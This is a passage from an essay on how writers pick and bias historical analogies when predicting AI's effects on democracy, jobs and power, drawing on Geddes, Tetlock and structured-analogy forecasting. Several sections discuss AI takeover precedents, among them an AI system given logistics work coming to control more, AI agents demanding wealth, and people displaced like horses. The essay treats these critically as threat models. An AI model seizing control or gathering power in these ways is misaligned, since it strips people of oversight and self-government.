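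Other countries had a harder time. The Napoleonic Wars killed several million people. In 1848 revolutions broke out in Paris, Vienna, Berlin and dozens of other cities. Within two years the old rulers had defeated most of them. The French army killed thousands of people when it retook Paris from the Commune in 1871. In 1917 the Bolsheviks, who called themselves Marxists, took power in Russia, and by the mid-twentieth century governments like theirs ruled about a third of humanity. Marx had expected revolution in the most industrial countries, so this hardly vindicates him. But the claim that liberal institutions steered society past the crisis fits Britain and the United States much better than Germany, which had become a leading industrial power well before its democracy collapsed in 1933.

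It is hard to say how far workers forced institutions to adapt. Organised pressure often failed. The Chartists, who campaigned for all men to have the vote, presented huge petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848, and Parliament rejected each one. Chartists also joined a wave of strikes in 1842 and won nothing from it. In 1867 the Conservatives extended the vote to more men, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. Wages had started to rise long before unions gained secure legal status in 1871.

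Yet workers' usefulness mattered even where their campaigns failed. Employers raised wages because they needed workers, and governments in 1918 could hardly refuse the vote to men returning from the trenches. Germany's chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance in the 1880s largely to draw workers away from the socialists. He was not a liberal, and his reforms show that a government can expand welfare without being very democratic if it fears its workers enough. Bargaining power was only part of the reason institutions adapted, but without it they would probably have responded more slowly and less generously.

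### Whether votes are enough without work

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Goldstein and Salib first reply that voters don't want to starve, so if AI displaced a large part of the workforce, demand for redistribution would be widespread and governments would respond with taxes and transfers. People would then spend the money, so companies would keep producing what people want even if machines did the work.

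The example of Britain's pensioners gives this answer some support. They can't strike, but they vote, and since 2011 governments have usually raised the state pension by the highest of price inflation, earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. However, most younger voters expect to draw a pension one day, and the state that pays it still depends on people who work.

Goldstein and Salib's second answer concerns oil states, which pessimists often use as a precedent. They cite the economist Hazem Beblawi, who said that a state becomes a "rentier" only if its income comes mainly from abroad and few citizens help earn it. Taxes on AI, they argue, would fall on domestic production, and owners could refuse to pay or threaten to shut the machines down, just as workers can strike. If governments redistributed enough, ordinary people would also buy shares in AI and become owners themselves.

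A small shareholder has less leverage than a worker, though. Nurses on strike withhold work that only nurses can do, while someone who owns a thousandth of a per cent of an AI company can sell the shares but can't switch off a data centre. Whoever controlled the machines would have the power to stop production. Spreading ownership would also take time, so it would have to start while ordinary voters still had other ways of insisting on it.

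Goldstein and Salib think that if a single private company owned all the AI labour, a democratic majority would find it politically easy to expropriate the company or regulate it heavily, although this would reduce growth somewhat. This assumes that officials and police would carry out the majority's decision. If the company's systems did most of the work of the tax office and the police, the majority would need the company's help to expropriate it. Goldstein and Salib do say that democratic politics might look very different depending on whether one government, a few firms or millions of people owned the AI.

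They also aren't sure that rulers would stop fearing revolt, which in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory led the rich to concede the vote. New technology might put powerful weapons within ordinary people's reach, which could give rulers more to fear. This idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but one remedy he considered was far more intrusive policing, which would hardly strengthen citizens. Goldstein and Salib add that AI agents with goals of their own might demand a share of the wealth. But a ruler could buy off those agents without giving humans anything.

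Goldstein and Salib's most interesting reply is that people might keep their economic value. Suppose an AI could spend an hour either earning £1,000 in drug research or cleaning ten offices. A person who cleans one office frees six minutes of AI time, worth £100, so it makes sense to pay the cleaner up to £100. The wage rises with the value of the AI's other work. But if computing became so plentiful that an extra hour of AI time cost only £1 in electricity and had no more valuable use, the most anyone would pay the cleaner is 10p. Wages could also fall below the cost of living if AI competed with people for energy or land. Goldstein and Salib don't claim to know which will happen. Their case for continuity is much stronger if human work stays scarce and valuable, because voters would then keep much of the leverage that nineteenth-century workers had.

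### Whether technology hurts before it helps

Popular writing about AI often turns this history into a simple lesson. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds in its full title that "History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". John Stossel argues much the same in Townhall's *Free AI* (2026). He says predictions of mass unemployment from automation have repeatedly failed, and quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who calls technology "a friend of humanity".

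*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an online essay, accepts that technology has helped people in the long run but disputes that it helped those who lived through the change. Early farmers had worse diets and more disease than foragers, and the essay estimates that health was poorer for about ten thousand years before the benefits arrived. Industrial towns had high death rates, especially among children, until sewers and clean water lowered them. Vaccines, sanitation, refrigerators and bicycles, however, helped from the start. The essay proposes a rule that technologies which directly meet a need help at once, while those that change production or coordination first strengthen people who are already powerful.

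The evidence for this rule is thin. The essay's wider list of cases came from ChatGPT, in reply to what the essay calls "an admittedly leading question", after a neutral question had produced a list with no harms on it. The essay also claims that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840. That can't be right, because it would be most of the people who had jobs, and many of them were farm workers, servants or craftsmen. The essay does state its confidence openly, giving odds of two to one that, if superintelligent AI has led to a fairly good future by 2040, people will widely agree that some period on the way was clearly worse for it.

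The two lessons can both be true of Britain, because they describe different generations. By Allen's figures, someone who started work in 1800 saw no rise in the average real wage over the next thirty years, while someone who started in 1860 saw it nearly double by 1900. Charles Feinstein's 1998 estimates, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, also account for unemployment, family size and the costs of town life. They show that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

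To choose between the two readings, researchers would need a list of major technologies chosen before anyone looked at their effects, and a fixed period, perhaps the first thirty years of wide use. For each technology, they would compare the wages, health and length of life of the people it affected with a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without it. Using that estimate can reverse the conclusion. Crafts calculates that population growth like Britain's between 1770 and 1820 would, in earlier times, have cut real wages by about a quarter. By that standard, a rise of 12 per cent was a good result, and workers gained from industry even during the pause.

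Evidence about AI itself could arrive sooner. Sharma (2026) writes in *No fear of the future* that steam, electricity and information technology all eventually raised the rewards of moderately skilled office workers, whom AI may put out of work. If these workers' pay keeps up with output per worker over the next decade, the optimists' reading will look better. If it falls behind, the decisive test of Goldstein and Salib's view will be what governments do as revenue from wage taxes shrinks. Goldstein and Salib expect democracies to make up workers' lost income through redistribution, and the incomes of people without jobs, after taxes and benefits, would show whether that was happening.

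## How the choice of cases and differences biases the comparison

Writers can bias a historical comparison through which case they choose or which of its differences from the present they mention, even if everything they say is true. Goldstein and Salib reason from Victorian Britain, while writers who fear for democracy often reason from oil states. Both could describe their cases accurately and still disagree because they started from different ones.

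### How a list of differences exaggerates

The bias in a list of differences is fairly easy to calculate. Suppose that government has 20 features and that we could score how much each has changed since 1300. The average score is 50, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 20. Suppose also that the features change independently and that their scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A writer who wants to show how strange the Middle Ages were will mention the three features that changed most. On average, the largest of 20 such scores is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, the next is 1.41 above it and the third is 1.13 above it. Together they average

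$$\frac{1.87+1.41+1.13}{3}\approx 1.47$$

standard deviations above the mean, which is a score of about 79. Readers who take the three as typical will think that government changed by 79 points instead of 50. A writer who prefers continuity can mention the three features that changed least, and readers will then think that it changed by only 21.

Knowing more history can make this worse, because it gives the writer more features to pick from.

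| Features the writer knows about | Average of the three largest changes | Average of the three smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 39 |
| 20 | 79 | 21 |
| 100 | 94 | 6 |

This estimate assumes that the features are independent. If every pair has the same correlation $r$, the exaggeration is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. Turchin and colleagues found a typical correlation of about 0.74 between the characteristics of past societies. If changes in government were correlated that strongly, the three largest would overstate typical change by about 0.75 standard deviations, half as much as if they were independent. The correlation is probably weaker, since government was one of the hardest characteristics to predict from the others. Assuming a bell curve may also understate the exaggeration. A few features, such as the share of income paid in tax, have changed enormously, and such extreme values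 make a list of striking differences even less typical.

Comparing the most striking features of a past change and a future one probably makes the future one look too profound by comparison. Picking striking features exaggerates both changes, and the exaggerations cancel out if the two sets of changes are equally spread out. But imagined changes probably vary more than recorded ones, because nobody can check them. Suppose that the typical feature changes by 50 points in both cases, with a standard deviation of 20 for the past and 30 for the future. The three largest changes then average 79 points for the past and 94 for the future.

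The choice of cases can reverse a conclusion about the direction of change. Even if changes in ordinary people's control over their rulers averaged zero, the three largest gains would suggest steady progress towards popular rule, and the three largest losses would suggest a long decline. There are real examples of both. Nearly all adults can now vote. But a prosperous merchant in medieval Siena had a reasonable chance of governing in person, because the city replaced its ruling council, the Nine, every two months, and no medieval ruler could monitor people as closely as a modern state can.

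### Categories, records and hindsight

When writers choose which features to compare, they usually think of the ones that matter to people now. Lorenzetti's frescoes in the council room of Siena's magistrates show a different set. They represent good government through figures such as Peace, Justice, Faith and Charity, and bad government through figures such as Avarice, Pride and Division. No figure represents tax revenue or the right to vote. If we compared governments by whether their citizens lived in concord, it would be hard to say how much Siena's has improved since 1338.

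Present-day categories can understate change as well as exaggerate it. They make the growth of government look large, but they leave out things that medieval people cared about and few people now would think of. During King John's quarrel with the pope, for example, the English clergy stopped holding most church services between 1208 and 1214 and refused most people burial in consecrated ground. A list of differences that omits this misses a large change in how a dispute between rulers could affect an ordinary family. By the same reasoning, lists of how AI might change government probably leave out some of what people in 2100 will care about most.

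Modern readers may also expect history to contain sharp breaks. In *Getting Back to Normal*, the historian Daniel Woolf argues that the late Enlightenment left a "normalized sense of fundamental rupture", with the French Revolution as the main example. He thinks people now fetishise disruption, though they also still reconstruct history as a continuous tradition. If he is right, the contrast between "medieval" and "modern" appeals to readers partly because people have been in the habit of expecting such breaks for about two centuries.

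The uneven survival of records also biases the comparison. An institution that lasts usually looks after its archives, while one that closes may leave its papers to rot. Suppose that half of 100 medieval courts and councils were still working in 1800, and that records survive for 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Historians would then have documents from 40 bodies that lasted and 10 that didn't, and might overstate continuity by concluding that four fifths of medieval institutions lasted. But people also write more down when they are suing or taxing each other than when nothing is wrong, so the same archives can make medieval life look more quarrelsome than it was.

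Hindsight bias is the tendency to see what happened as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 using a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of his subjects knew about. He described the events leading up to it and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some groups which outcome had occurred, naming a different one to each group, and each group gave the outcome it was told a higher probability.

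A reader who knows that the Sienese Republic surrendered in 1555 will easily see the plague, the mercenaries and the debts as steps towards that end. A citizen in 1338 could not know the outcome. The regime of the Nine fell 17 years later, but the republic lasted another two centuries, so someone who correctly predicted the regime's fall could still have been quite wrong about the republic's future. *Why Democracies Survive* gives a modern example. Daniel Ortega evaded Nicaragua's term limits and was re-elected president in 2011 in a controversial but hotly contested race. His path to one-man rule is much easier to see now than it was then.

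Because we know how past upheavals ended, they seem more orderly than the present, which can make our own situation look uniquely chaotic. Hindsight can also be falsely comforting. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* remarks that "we chuckle" at old stories about new technology, although the fears in them were real. People remember failed warnings as panics, but they don't laugh at warnings that came true, such as British handloom weavers' fears about what the power loom would do to their trade.

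In *Don't Panic*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank, Higgins (2026) writes that history shows fears about technology and jobs are "usually misplaced". His opening example is farming, which went from employing most people to employing few without mass unemployment. The example is sound, but one example can't show how often such fears are misplaced.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

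*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows that researchers can draw wrong conclusions when they choose cases because the outcome they want to explain occurred. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries grew quickly often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept tight control over workers while their economies grew fastest, and several scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. But these cases show only what successful countries had in common, and countries that stayed poor might have repressed their workers just as much.

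Geddes tested whether labour repression was linked to economic growth by comparing developing countries' repression scores with their growth in output per person between 1960 and 1982. She scored each country from 1 to 4, using American government reports on human rights. India, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, scored 1, and Syria scored 4. In East Asia, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 per cent, and the relationship was slightly negative. Among countries at least as advanced as South Korea, it accounted for 1 per cent.

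The East Asian result is a useful warning because a researcher could have chosen those countries for their location, without looking at growth. Growth there averaged 5.2 per cent a year, against 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing by region was almost the same as choosing by success. Geddes doesn't claim to have disproved the theory. Her comparison was simple, and controlling for other causes might reveal an effect.

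Geddes also re-examined the sociologist Theda Skocpol's explanation of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Skocpol argued that foreign military threats set off a crisis, which became a revolution if landowners were strong enough to block reform and peasant villages were independent enough to rebel. Skocpol tested parts of this against countries that had no revolution, but not the part about foreign threats. To test that part, Geddes found nine Latin American countries that met the conditions about landowners and villages, and looked for military defeats that involved invasion or loss of territory. She allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow.

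| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| After a serious defeat | 1 (Bolivia, 1952) | 7 |
| Without one | 2 (Mexico, 1910; Nicaragua, 1979) | All other periods |

Under a looser definition of threat, Mexico and Nicaragua might count as threatened. Geddes thinks such a definition would also add dozens of years in which a threatened country had no revolution.

The economic precedents for AI fit the same kind of table. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, would give equal weight to electrification, the postwar boom and information technology. The postwar boom had no radical new technology behind it, so, like the Nicaraguan revolution, it is an outcome without the supposed cause. Information technology is closer to a cause with a disappointing outcome, because its benefits came late and lasted perhaps only ten years. Someone who knew only about electrification might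 expect AI's benefits to be slow but large. Considering all three episodes makes large benefits much less certain, though three episodes are far too few to give a probability.

Hadshar's comparison starts from Siena, whose form of government ended. She could have started instead from the small republic of San Marino, which has had two elected heads of state at a time since the thirteenth century, or from Andorra, which still has two princes under an agreement of 1278, although one is now the president of France. Choosing these places because they lasted would also be misleading. To find out how durable medieval governments were, we would need to list those that existed in 1300 and record what happened to each. On a list of Italian communes, Siena would probably look ordinary and San Marino very unusual. A list that included kingdoms and the papacy would contain more survivors.

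*Insights and Pitfalls*, by the political scientists David Collier and James Mahoney, argues that researchers who study a few cases closely should worry about selection bias even if they don't care whether their findings apply elsewhere. That would also apply to a writer who uses Siena only as an illustration. Geddes accepts that cases chosen by outcome are good for working out the details of how something happened and for suggesting causes, but says they can't test the theories they suggest. The rule for choosing cases is one of the few things a researcher controls. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) compared such rules in computer simulations and found that some were much more reliable than others.

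### Fascism as a precedent

People who worry about democracy often compare the present with Italy in 1922 or Germany in 1933. In *Why Democracies Survive*, the political scientists Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao argue that these two cases "are notorious because they were terribly exceptional". They therefore looked at 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019 to include the many times when people feared for a democracy and it survived.

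Their figures for 2000 to 2019 show the difference this makes. A democracy counts as having backslid if its score on a standard index fell by at least a tenth of the scale.

| | Broke down | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Backslid first | 8 | 22 |
| Did not | 20 | About 75 |

Someone who studied only the first cell would see eight democracies backslide and then break down, and might conclude that backsliding leads to dictatorship. Across the whole table, about 27 per cent of democracies that backslid broke down, compared with 21 per cent of the rest. The gap is small, though the comparison is rough because the last cell counts countries and the others count periods of democracy.

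The table also has a selection problem because it stops in 2019. A democracy that began to backslide in 2015 had only four years to break down. Brownlee and Miao cite a study of democracies since 1900 in which more than two thirds of those that backslid eventually broke down. The two results may differ because of the definitions or the periods covered, but a longer follow-up would certainly give more democracies time to break down.

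The Italian and German cases were exceptional because of what the regimes did after democracy fell. Losing democracy was common at the time, since nearly two thirds of the world's democracies fell in the 1920s and 1930s. Estonia and Greece, whose democracies also fell in the 1930s, are less notorious precedents, but they come from the same unusually dangerous decades. Brownlee and Miao found that every later period was safer for democracies. Their result weakens a forecast based on Weimar Germany, but not the more modest claim that an elected government in an industrial country can end in dictatorship.

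### Where the story stops

A writer who has chosen a case still has to decide when it ends. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, whose study of inflation in Chile ended in 1961. Inflation had just fallen from 33 per cent in 1959 to 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961. Hirschman suggested that groups competing for a larger share of national income would learn that pushing up prices was futile, and inflation would then come under control. Instead, it rose again and became hyperinflation in the 1970s. Geddes attributes the lower inflation of 1960 and 1961 to the policies of a conservative president who had won office with only 31 per cent of the vote.

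Comparisons between AI and railways vary in the same way. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate that American spending on data centres will average 3.63 per cent of national output a year, against 2.24 per cent for railways between 1870 and 1890. The comparison of scale is fairly precise, but we can't tell from it what to expect afterwards.

WBUR's *Is the AI boom reminiscent of the 1870s railroad boom* (2026) reports the fears of the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed, who recalls that the railroad boom ended in a financial crisis. Prospect focuses more on the politics of the following years, when railway wealth helped corrupt American government and reform took decades. Hackaday's *Railway Mania As A Cautionary Tale* (2026) looks at Britain, where many railway companies collapsed after 1847 but people still needed trains. It expects people to keep needing AI too, though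 it says the comparison fails on the kind of infrastructure each boom leaves behind. The three accounts of the railways are compatible, but they offer different lessons because they end at different points and follow different people.

In The Irish Times' *Before the golden age of AI must come the crash, history suggests* (2025), the economist Carlota Perez describes five technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century in which speculation and upheaval came before widespread benefits. She says she has "not seen a golden age happening without a crash". But because she starts from golden ages and looks back for crashes, her comparison doesn't show how often a crash leads to a golden age, which an investor would want to know. The South Sea Company's share price collapsed in 1720, and its shareholders got no golden age. Perez also warns that the end of an AI bubble could cause "gigantic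 instability", so she doesn't treat a golden age as automatic.

People can always escape an unwelcome historical lesson by pointing out a difference between the cases. City Journal's *How Will AI Shape Our Future?* rejects the railway comparison partly because AI is not a transportation technology, and instead compares AI with the rise of the chemical industry. But AI isn't a branch of chemistry either, so that kind of difference can't justify choosing one comparison over the other. The article's better reason is that chemistry, like AI, changed how many other industries worked. That similarity could matter for a claim about how widely AI will spread, but it has little bearing on whether investors will lose their money.

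### Comforting and frightening precedents

In *Against historic normalization* (October 2026), the historian Adam Tooze argues that popular analogies usually have an unstated, reassuring ending. Fascism lost, and the West managed the nuclear arms race and won the Cold War. Calling the present an "interregnum" implies that a new order is on its way, and the idea that countries tend to get stuck at middle incomes implies that China's growth must end. People who feel uncertain can therefore take comfort from an analogy without noticing that the comfort comes from their choice of analogy. Tooze adds that we talk about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, more readily than about Hiroshima.

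Tooze's own objection to the Manhattan Project comparison is that the political economy differs, because the scientists who built the bomb worked for a government, while trillionaires and junk bonds finance AI. He repeats a colleague's point that ending the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. This is a good objection if the question is whether anyone will stop AI development, because it concerns the economic damage that stopping could do. It would matter much less to whether inspectors could detect a secret programme.

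His claim about comfort is harder to accept as a general rule, because he illustrates it with analogies that comfort people. The clearest counterexample is *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay by the economist James Miller. It gives precedents, hardly any of them consoling, for thirteen ways in which artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could go wrong. Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire with a small force and local allies. A few thousand Normans and their allies took England. The East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up governing much of India. Similarly, an AI system brought in to run logistics might come to control more than logistics.

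Matthew Lowenstein presented a paper at the Hoover Institution on "the obsolescence of the horse", which compares people living alongside superintelligence with horses living alongside people. He argues that neither trade nor competition between AI systems would be likely to protect us. Tooze could fairly reply that he was describing the analogies people use casually, and that Miller and Lowenstein set out to alarm. Nobody seems to have sampled such analogies and tallied how they end.

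Miller's selection has the opposite bias. He wanted cases in which a pattern had "already caused serious harm", so he left out cases in which it hadn't. A commenter on the essay agrees that including "successful defenses" would have made it stronger. Such cases are easy to find. The Normans also invaded the Byzantine Empire in 1081 but had to withdraw within a few years. Ethiopia defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896, during the European conquest of Africa that Miller cites. Communists in Berlin tried to seize power in January 1919, little more than a year after the Bolsheviks succeeded in Petrograd, but failed within about a week. Miller says religious orders often find that controlling kings and schools is the best way to save souls, but the Carthusians, a medieval order of near-hermits, mostly stayed in their cells instead of seeking such control.

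Miller also tends to end his stories when the stronger side wins. The East India Company lost its territories to the British Crown in 1858, the Manchu dynasty fell in 1912, and most African colonies were independent by the end of the 1960s. The losing side doesn't always recover, though, and the Aztec Empire never did. Miller could say that a superintelligence, unlike a dynasty, would never weaken. That may be true, but it is a claim about AI that none of these precedents supports.

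Miller was also pessimistic about the subject in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, where he put humanity's chance of survival at between 10 and 40 per cent. His pessimism makes it more important to know what he left out of the catalogue, though it doesn't make his examples false. He also wrote the catalogue with extensive help from AI, which can search far more history than a person can remember. As with the list of features, a bigger pool makes it easier to find extreme examples.

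Much of this hardly matters for Miller's stated purpose, which was to show that fears about superintelligence resemble past events and are not just fantasy. The single case of Cortés is enough to show that a small force can bring down an empire. But Miller also writes that history "often" shows the stronger party dictating the future, and supporting that claim requires counting the failures as well. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) starts from reference classes instead, which at least raises the question of how many cases ended without a catastrophe.

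### Views of history behind views of AI

People may choose different precedents because they already disagree about how technology develops. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that this explains much of the dispute over whether AI will transform society. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and sceptics, and find that they differ on three largely non-technical questions: whether a machine could be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will keep accelerating, hold steady or stall.

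Conclusions about the pace of progress can depend on the period chosen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil draws a single curve of accelerating progress from the Big Bang through the evolution of brains to the merging of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. Some economists look only at recent decades and find that a given amount of research yields about half as much as it did 13 years earlier. Kurzweil also had to choose his milestones, and people can name a much larger number of important events from the past century than from any century of the Stone Age, which by itself would make progress appear to speed up.

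Fisher and Severini think these questions have no scientific answers. That seems too strong, because some of the forecasts in their own account have failed. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had extrapolated from the growth of coal output, predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a sceptic who thinks growth always levels off, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use in 2005 and expected use to settle at around 72 per cent of people. It is now about 92 per cent in the United States. A long enough run of failed forecasts should count against a view of history, although a single failure doesn't refute it.

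Expert surveys can also be biased by who is included. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's style of argument and relied instead on surveys of AI researchers, who mostly expected human-level AI by the middle of this century. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' organisers, and that only 31 per cent of those invited to take the more recent survey replied. Researchers who thought the subject was silly had less reason to attend or to answer, so the surveys may have selected people who already shared the view of history that Bostrom was trying not to rely on.

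### Which claims survive a biased choice

Most of these biases don't undermine a claim that something is possible, because such a claim needs only one true example. Siena's commune did end, whatever Hadshar's reasons for choosing it, and the three largest changes since 1300 are the right evidence that some features of government can change a great deal. Hindsight affects how likely an event seems, but not whether it happened. A possibility claim can still fail if the writer has the facts wrong, or if some difference would stop the same thing from happening again. Broader claims are also harder to defend, since examples of separate features that changed in different centuries don't show that all of them could change together in one decade.

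Claims about size lack this protection. The same 20 features gave an answer of 79 or 21, depending on which three the writer mentioned. Claims about direction are more vulnerable still. Choosing different features can make apparent progress look like decline, and choosing cases by their outcome can suggest a causal link that doesn't appear in a wider sample. Claims about timing depend heavily on the start and end points the writer chooses.

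Biased evidence can still support a claim about how much changed if the bias runs against that claim. The English parliament is often used as an example of continuity, yet its electorate has changed almost completely. Examples used to show rupture can likewise provide evidence of continuity. The Church's loss of political power is among the most dramatic differences between medieval England and the present, yet 26 bishops still sit in the House of Lords.

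## Whether historical analogies improve predictions

Writers might choose their cases badly and still predict well, so the accuracy of predictions based on past cases is worth checking directly. Nearly all the evidence concerns wars, disputes and government schemes that played out over weeks or years, not changes in the form of government.

### Irrelevant reminders

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested how easily a past event can affect a judgement about a new one. Students of international conflict read about an invented crisis, in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy, and recommended what the United States should do. Gilovich kept the basic facts the same but varied details that had no bearing on the decision. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another,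 refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War.

Students who read the version with allusions to the Second World War favoured stronger intervention than those who read the Vietnam version. They didn't rate the crisis as any more similar to the Second World War, so they probably didn't know what had influenced them. This suggests that people can respond to a resemblance they wouldn't defend if someone pointed it out. The experiment can't show that either group gave worse advice, because the crisis was invented and had no outcome.

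The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* reports a study in which a historical analogy in a public message moved opinion towards a foreign policy action by about 7 per cent. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026) also treats analogies as a way for leaders to win support. Both sources concern persuasion, and an analogy could persuade people equally well whether or not it led to accurate predictions.

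### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Leaders might reason from analogies or only use them to justify what they have already decided. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) investigated this by interviewing senior American officials and reading declassified documents about the decision to fight in Vietnam. He concluded that officials used analogies to work out what kind of situation they faced, what was at stake and which options might succeed.

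Three analogies mattered most. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and officials inferred that giving way in Vietnam would lead to a bigger war. In Korea, American troops had saved the South from a communist invasion. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces had defeated the French army, which suggested the Americans might lose too.

Khong gives the Korean analogy the most weight, partly because it explains how the Americans fought in Vietnam as well as why. China had entered the Korean War after American troops advanced towards its border. In 1965 President Johnson's advisers therefore preferred to increase the bombing gradually and rejected harsher options that might bring China in again.

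Officials did examine how Vietnam differed from earlier wars, but George Ball and McGeorge Bundy each found real differences in the analogy he disliked. Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed escalation, pointed out in 1964 that South Vietnam lacked the stable government and United Nations backing that South Korea had had, and that its enemy had not invaded openly across a border. Bundy, the national security adviser, argued in a June 1965 memo that France's defeat in Vietnam wasn't a useful analogy, because France had fought an unpopular colonial war under weak governments.

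The differences Ball identified between Korea and Vietnam were more relevant to whether an outside army could win. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that major communist powers directed the Korean War, while the Vietnam War had local roots. If so, officials understood Korea correctly but were wrong to assume that Vietnam was the same kind of war.

We can't tell from Vietnam how often analogies mislead, because it is one war and historians study it partly because it went badly. The analogy with Dien Bien Phu would also have given a fairly good forecast. But it was hard to know in 1965 which analogy to trust, and people can easily choose by political loyalty. When Schuman and Corning studied which analogy Americans chose for the Iraq war, 84 per cent of Democrats chose Vietnam, compared with 41 per cent of Republicans. Both groups were considering the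 same war, so at least one must have judged similarity by something besides the facts.

### Experts with one large idea

To measure the accuracy of expert forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts over nearly two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts typically estimated how likely something, such as a country's defence spending, was to rise, fall or stay about the same. Their forecasts were little more accurate than giving each outcome an equal chance, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends.

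Tetlock gave the experts a questionnaire about how they thought and used their answers to place them on a scale from "hedgehogs" to "foxes". Hedgehogs explain most things with one large idea, while foxes combine many smaller ones and expect exceptions. Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term questions in their own field, possibly because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their idea.

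Someone who relies on one analogy can fail in the same way as a hedgehog, though the two are not quite the same. A writer convinced that AI is the new printing press can fit almost any news into that story. But Tetlock's result may not fully apply to transformative change. Hedgehogs make more extreme predictions, so when something extraordinary happens, a few of them will have predicted it with great confidence. Foxes may do better partly because most things don't change much in a few years.

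Tetlock also found that when experts imagined in detail several ways a country might develop, the probabilities they gave to the separate possibilities added up to more than 100 per cent. This problem affected foxes more than hedgehogs. Each scenario became more believable as the experts thought about it. A long catalogue of historical precedents could have the same effect, even on an open-minded reader.

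In a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, Tetlock and his colleagues gave some randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training. It included advice to find comparable past cases and start from how often the outcome had occurred in them. The trained forecasters' accuracy scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than those of untrained volunteers. The training also covered other techniques, so the improvement can't be attributed to the use of comparable cases alone.

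There is similar evidence from AI systems. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared dozens of prompts for getting forecasts from language models. One told the model to consider the historical frequency of similar events (the base rate) before looking at the details. Most prompts made hardly any difference, but those that mentioned base rates helped slightly. The models were mainly from 2024, and newer ones might look for a base rate without a reminder.

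### Structured analogies

People usually think of one past case, notice what happened and predict the same thing again. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a more disciplined procedure, which can be set out in five steps:

1. Describe the target case and the possible outcomes precisely enough that people could later agree on which one occurred.
2. Ask experts to list as many similar cases as they can, before anyone works out which conclusion the list favours.
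3. Have each expert rate how similar each case is to the target, for example from 0 to 10.
4. Record how each case ended and match it to one of the target's possible outcomes.
5. Have someone else, the administrator, combine the ratings and outcomes into a forecast by a fixed rule.

The administrator might take the outcome of the most similar case or use a weighted average. If case $i$ has similarity $s_i$, and $x_i$ is 1 when the outcome occurred and 0 when it didn't, the estimated probability is

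$$P = \frac{\sum_i s_i x_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

The fixed rule matters because the expert no longer makes the forecast. An expert who wants a particular answer can still rate a convenient case highly, but others can see the rating and question it.

Green and Armstrong tested whether analogies improve predictions of decisions in eight conflict situations. Experts who used no set procedure were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 60 per cent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. But experts were not randomly assigned to that group, and people with such experience might have forecast better under any procedure.

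Later tests used a simpler version in which experts list and rate the analogies but then make the forecast themselves. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts about two schemes run by a European government. One offered students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. The experts predicted, for example, what share of eligible students would buy a laptop. Analogies reduced errors by 8.4 per cent, although the experts could recall only about one each. The experts who worked without analogies also gave ranges that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer, but on average only 38 per cent of those ranges did.

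In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission, so that nobody would remember the result. Everyone correctly answered the first two questions, which were easy. The third asked how far the mission would achieve its scientific objectives and offered five ranges, so a random guess had a 20 per cent chance of being right.

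| Test | Unaided judgement | Individuals using analogies | Groups discussing analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Armstrong: eight conflicts | 32% correct | 46% correct | Collaboration didn't help |
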